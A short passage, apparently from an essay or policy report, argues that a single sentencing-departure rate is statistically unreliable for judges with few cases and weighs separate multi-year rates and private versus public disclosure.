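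A single departure rate is also unreliable for a judge with few cases. If a judge's true rate is 18 percent, the rate measured over 100 cases could range from about 10 to 26 percent by chance alone. Voters and chief judges would learn more from separate rates for harsher and more lenient departures, calculated over several years. Giving judges the figures privately would remove some of the pressure to agree, but the public could not see which judges ever depart.
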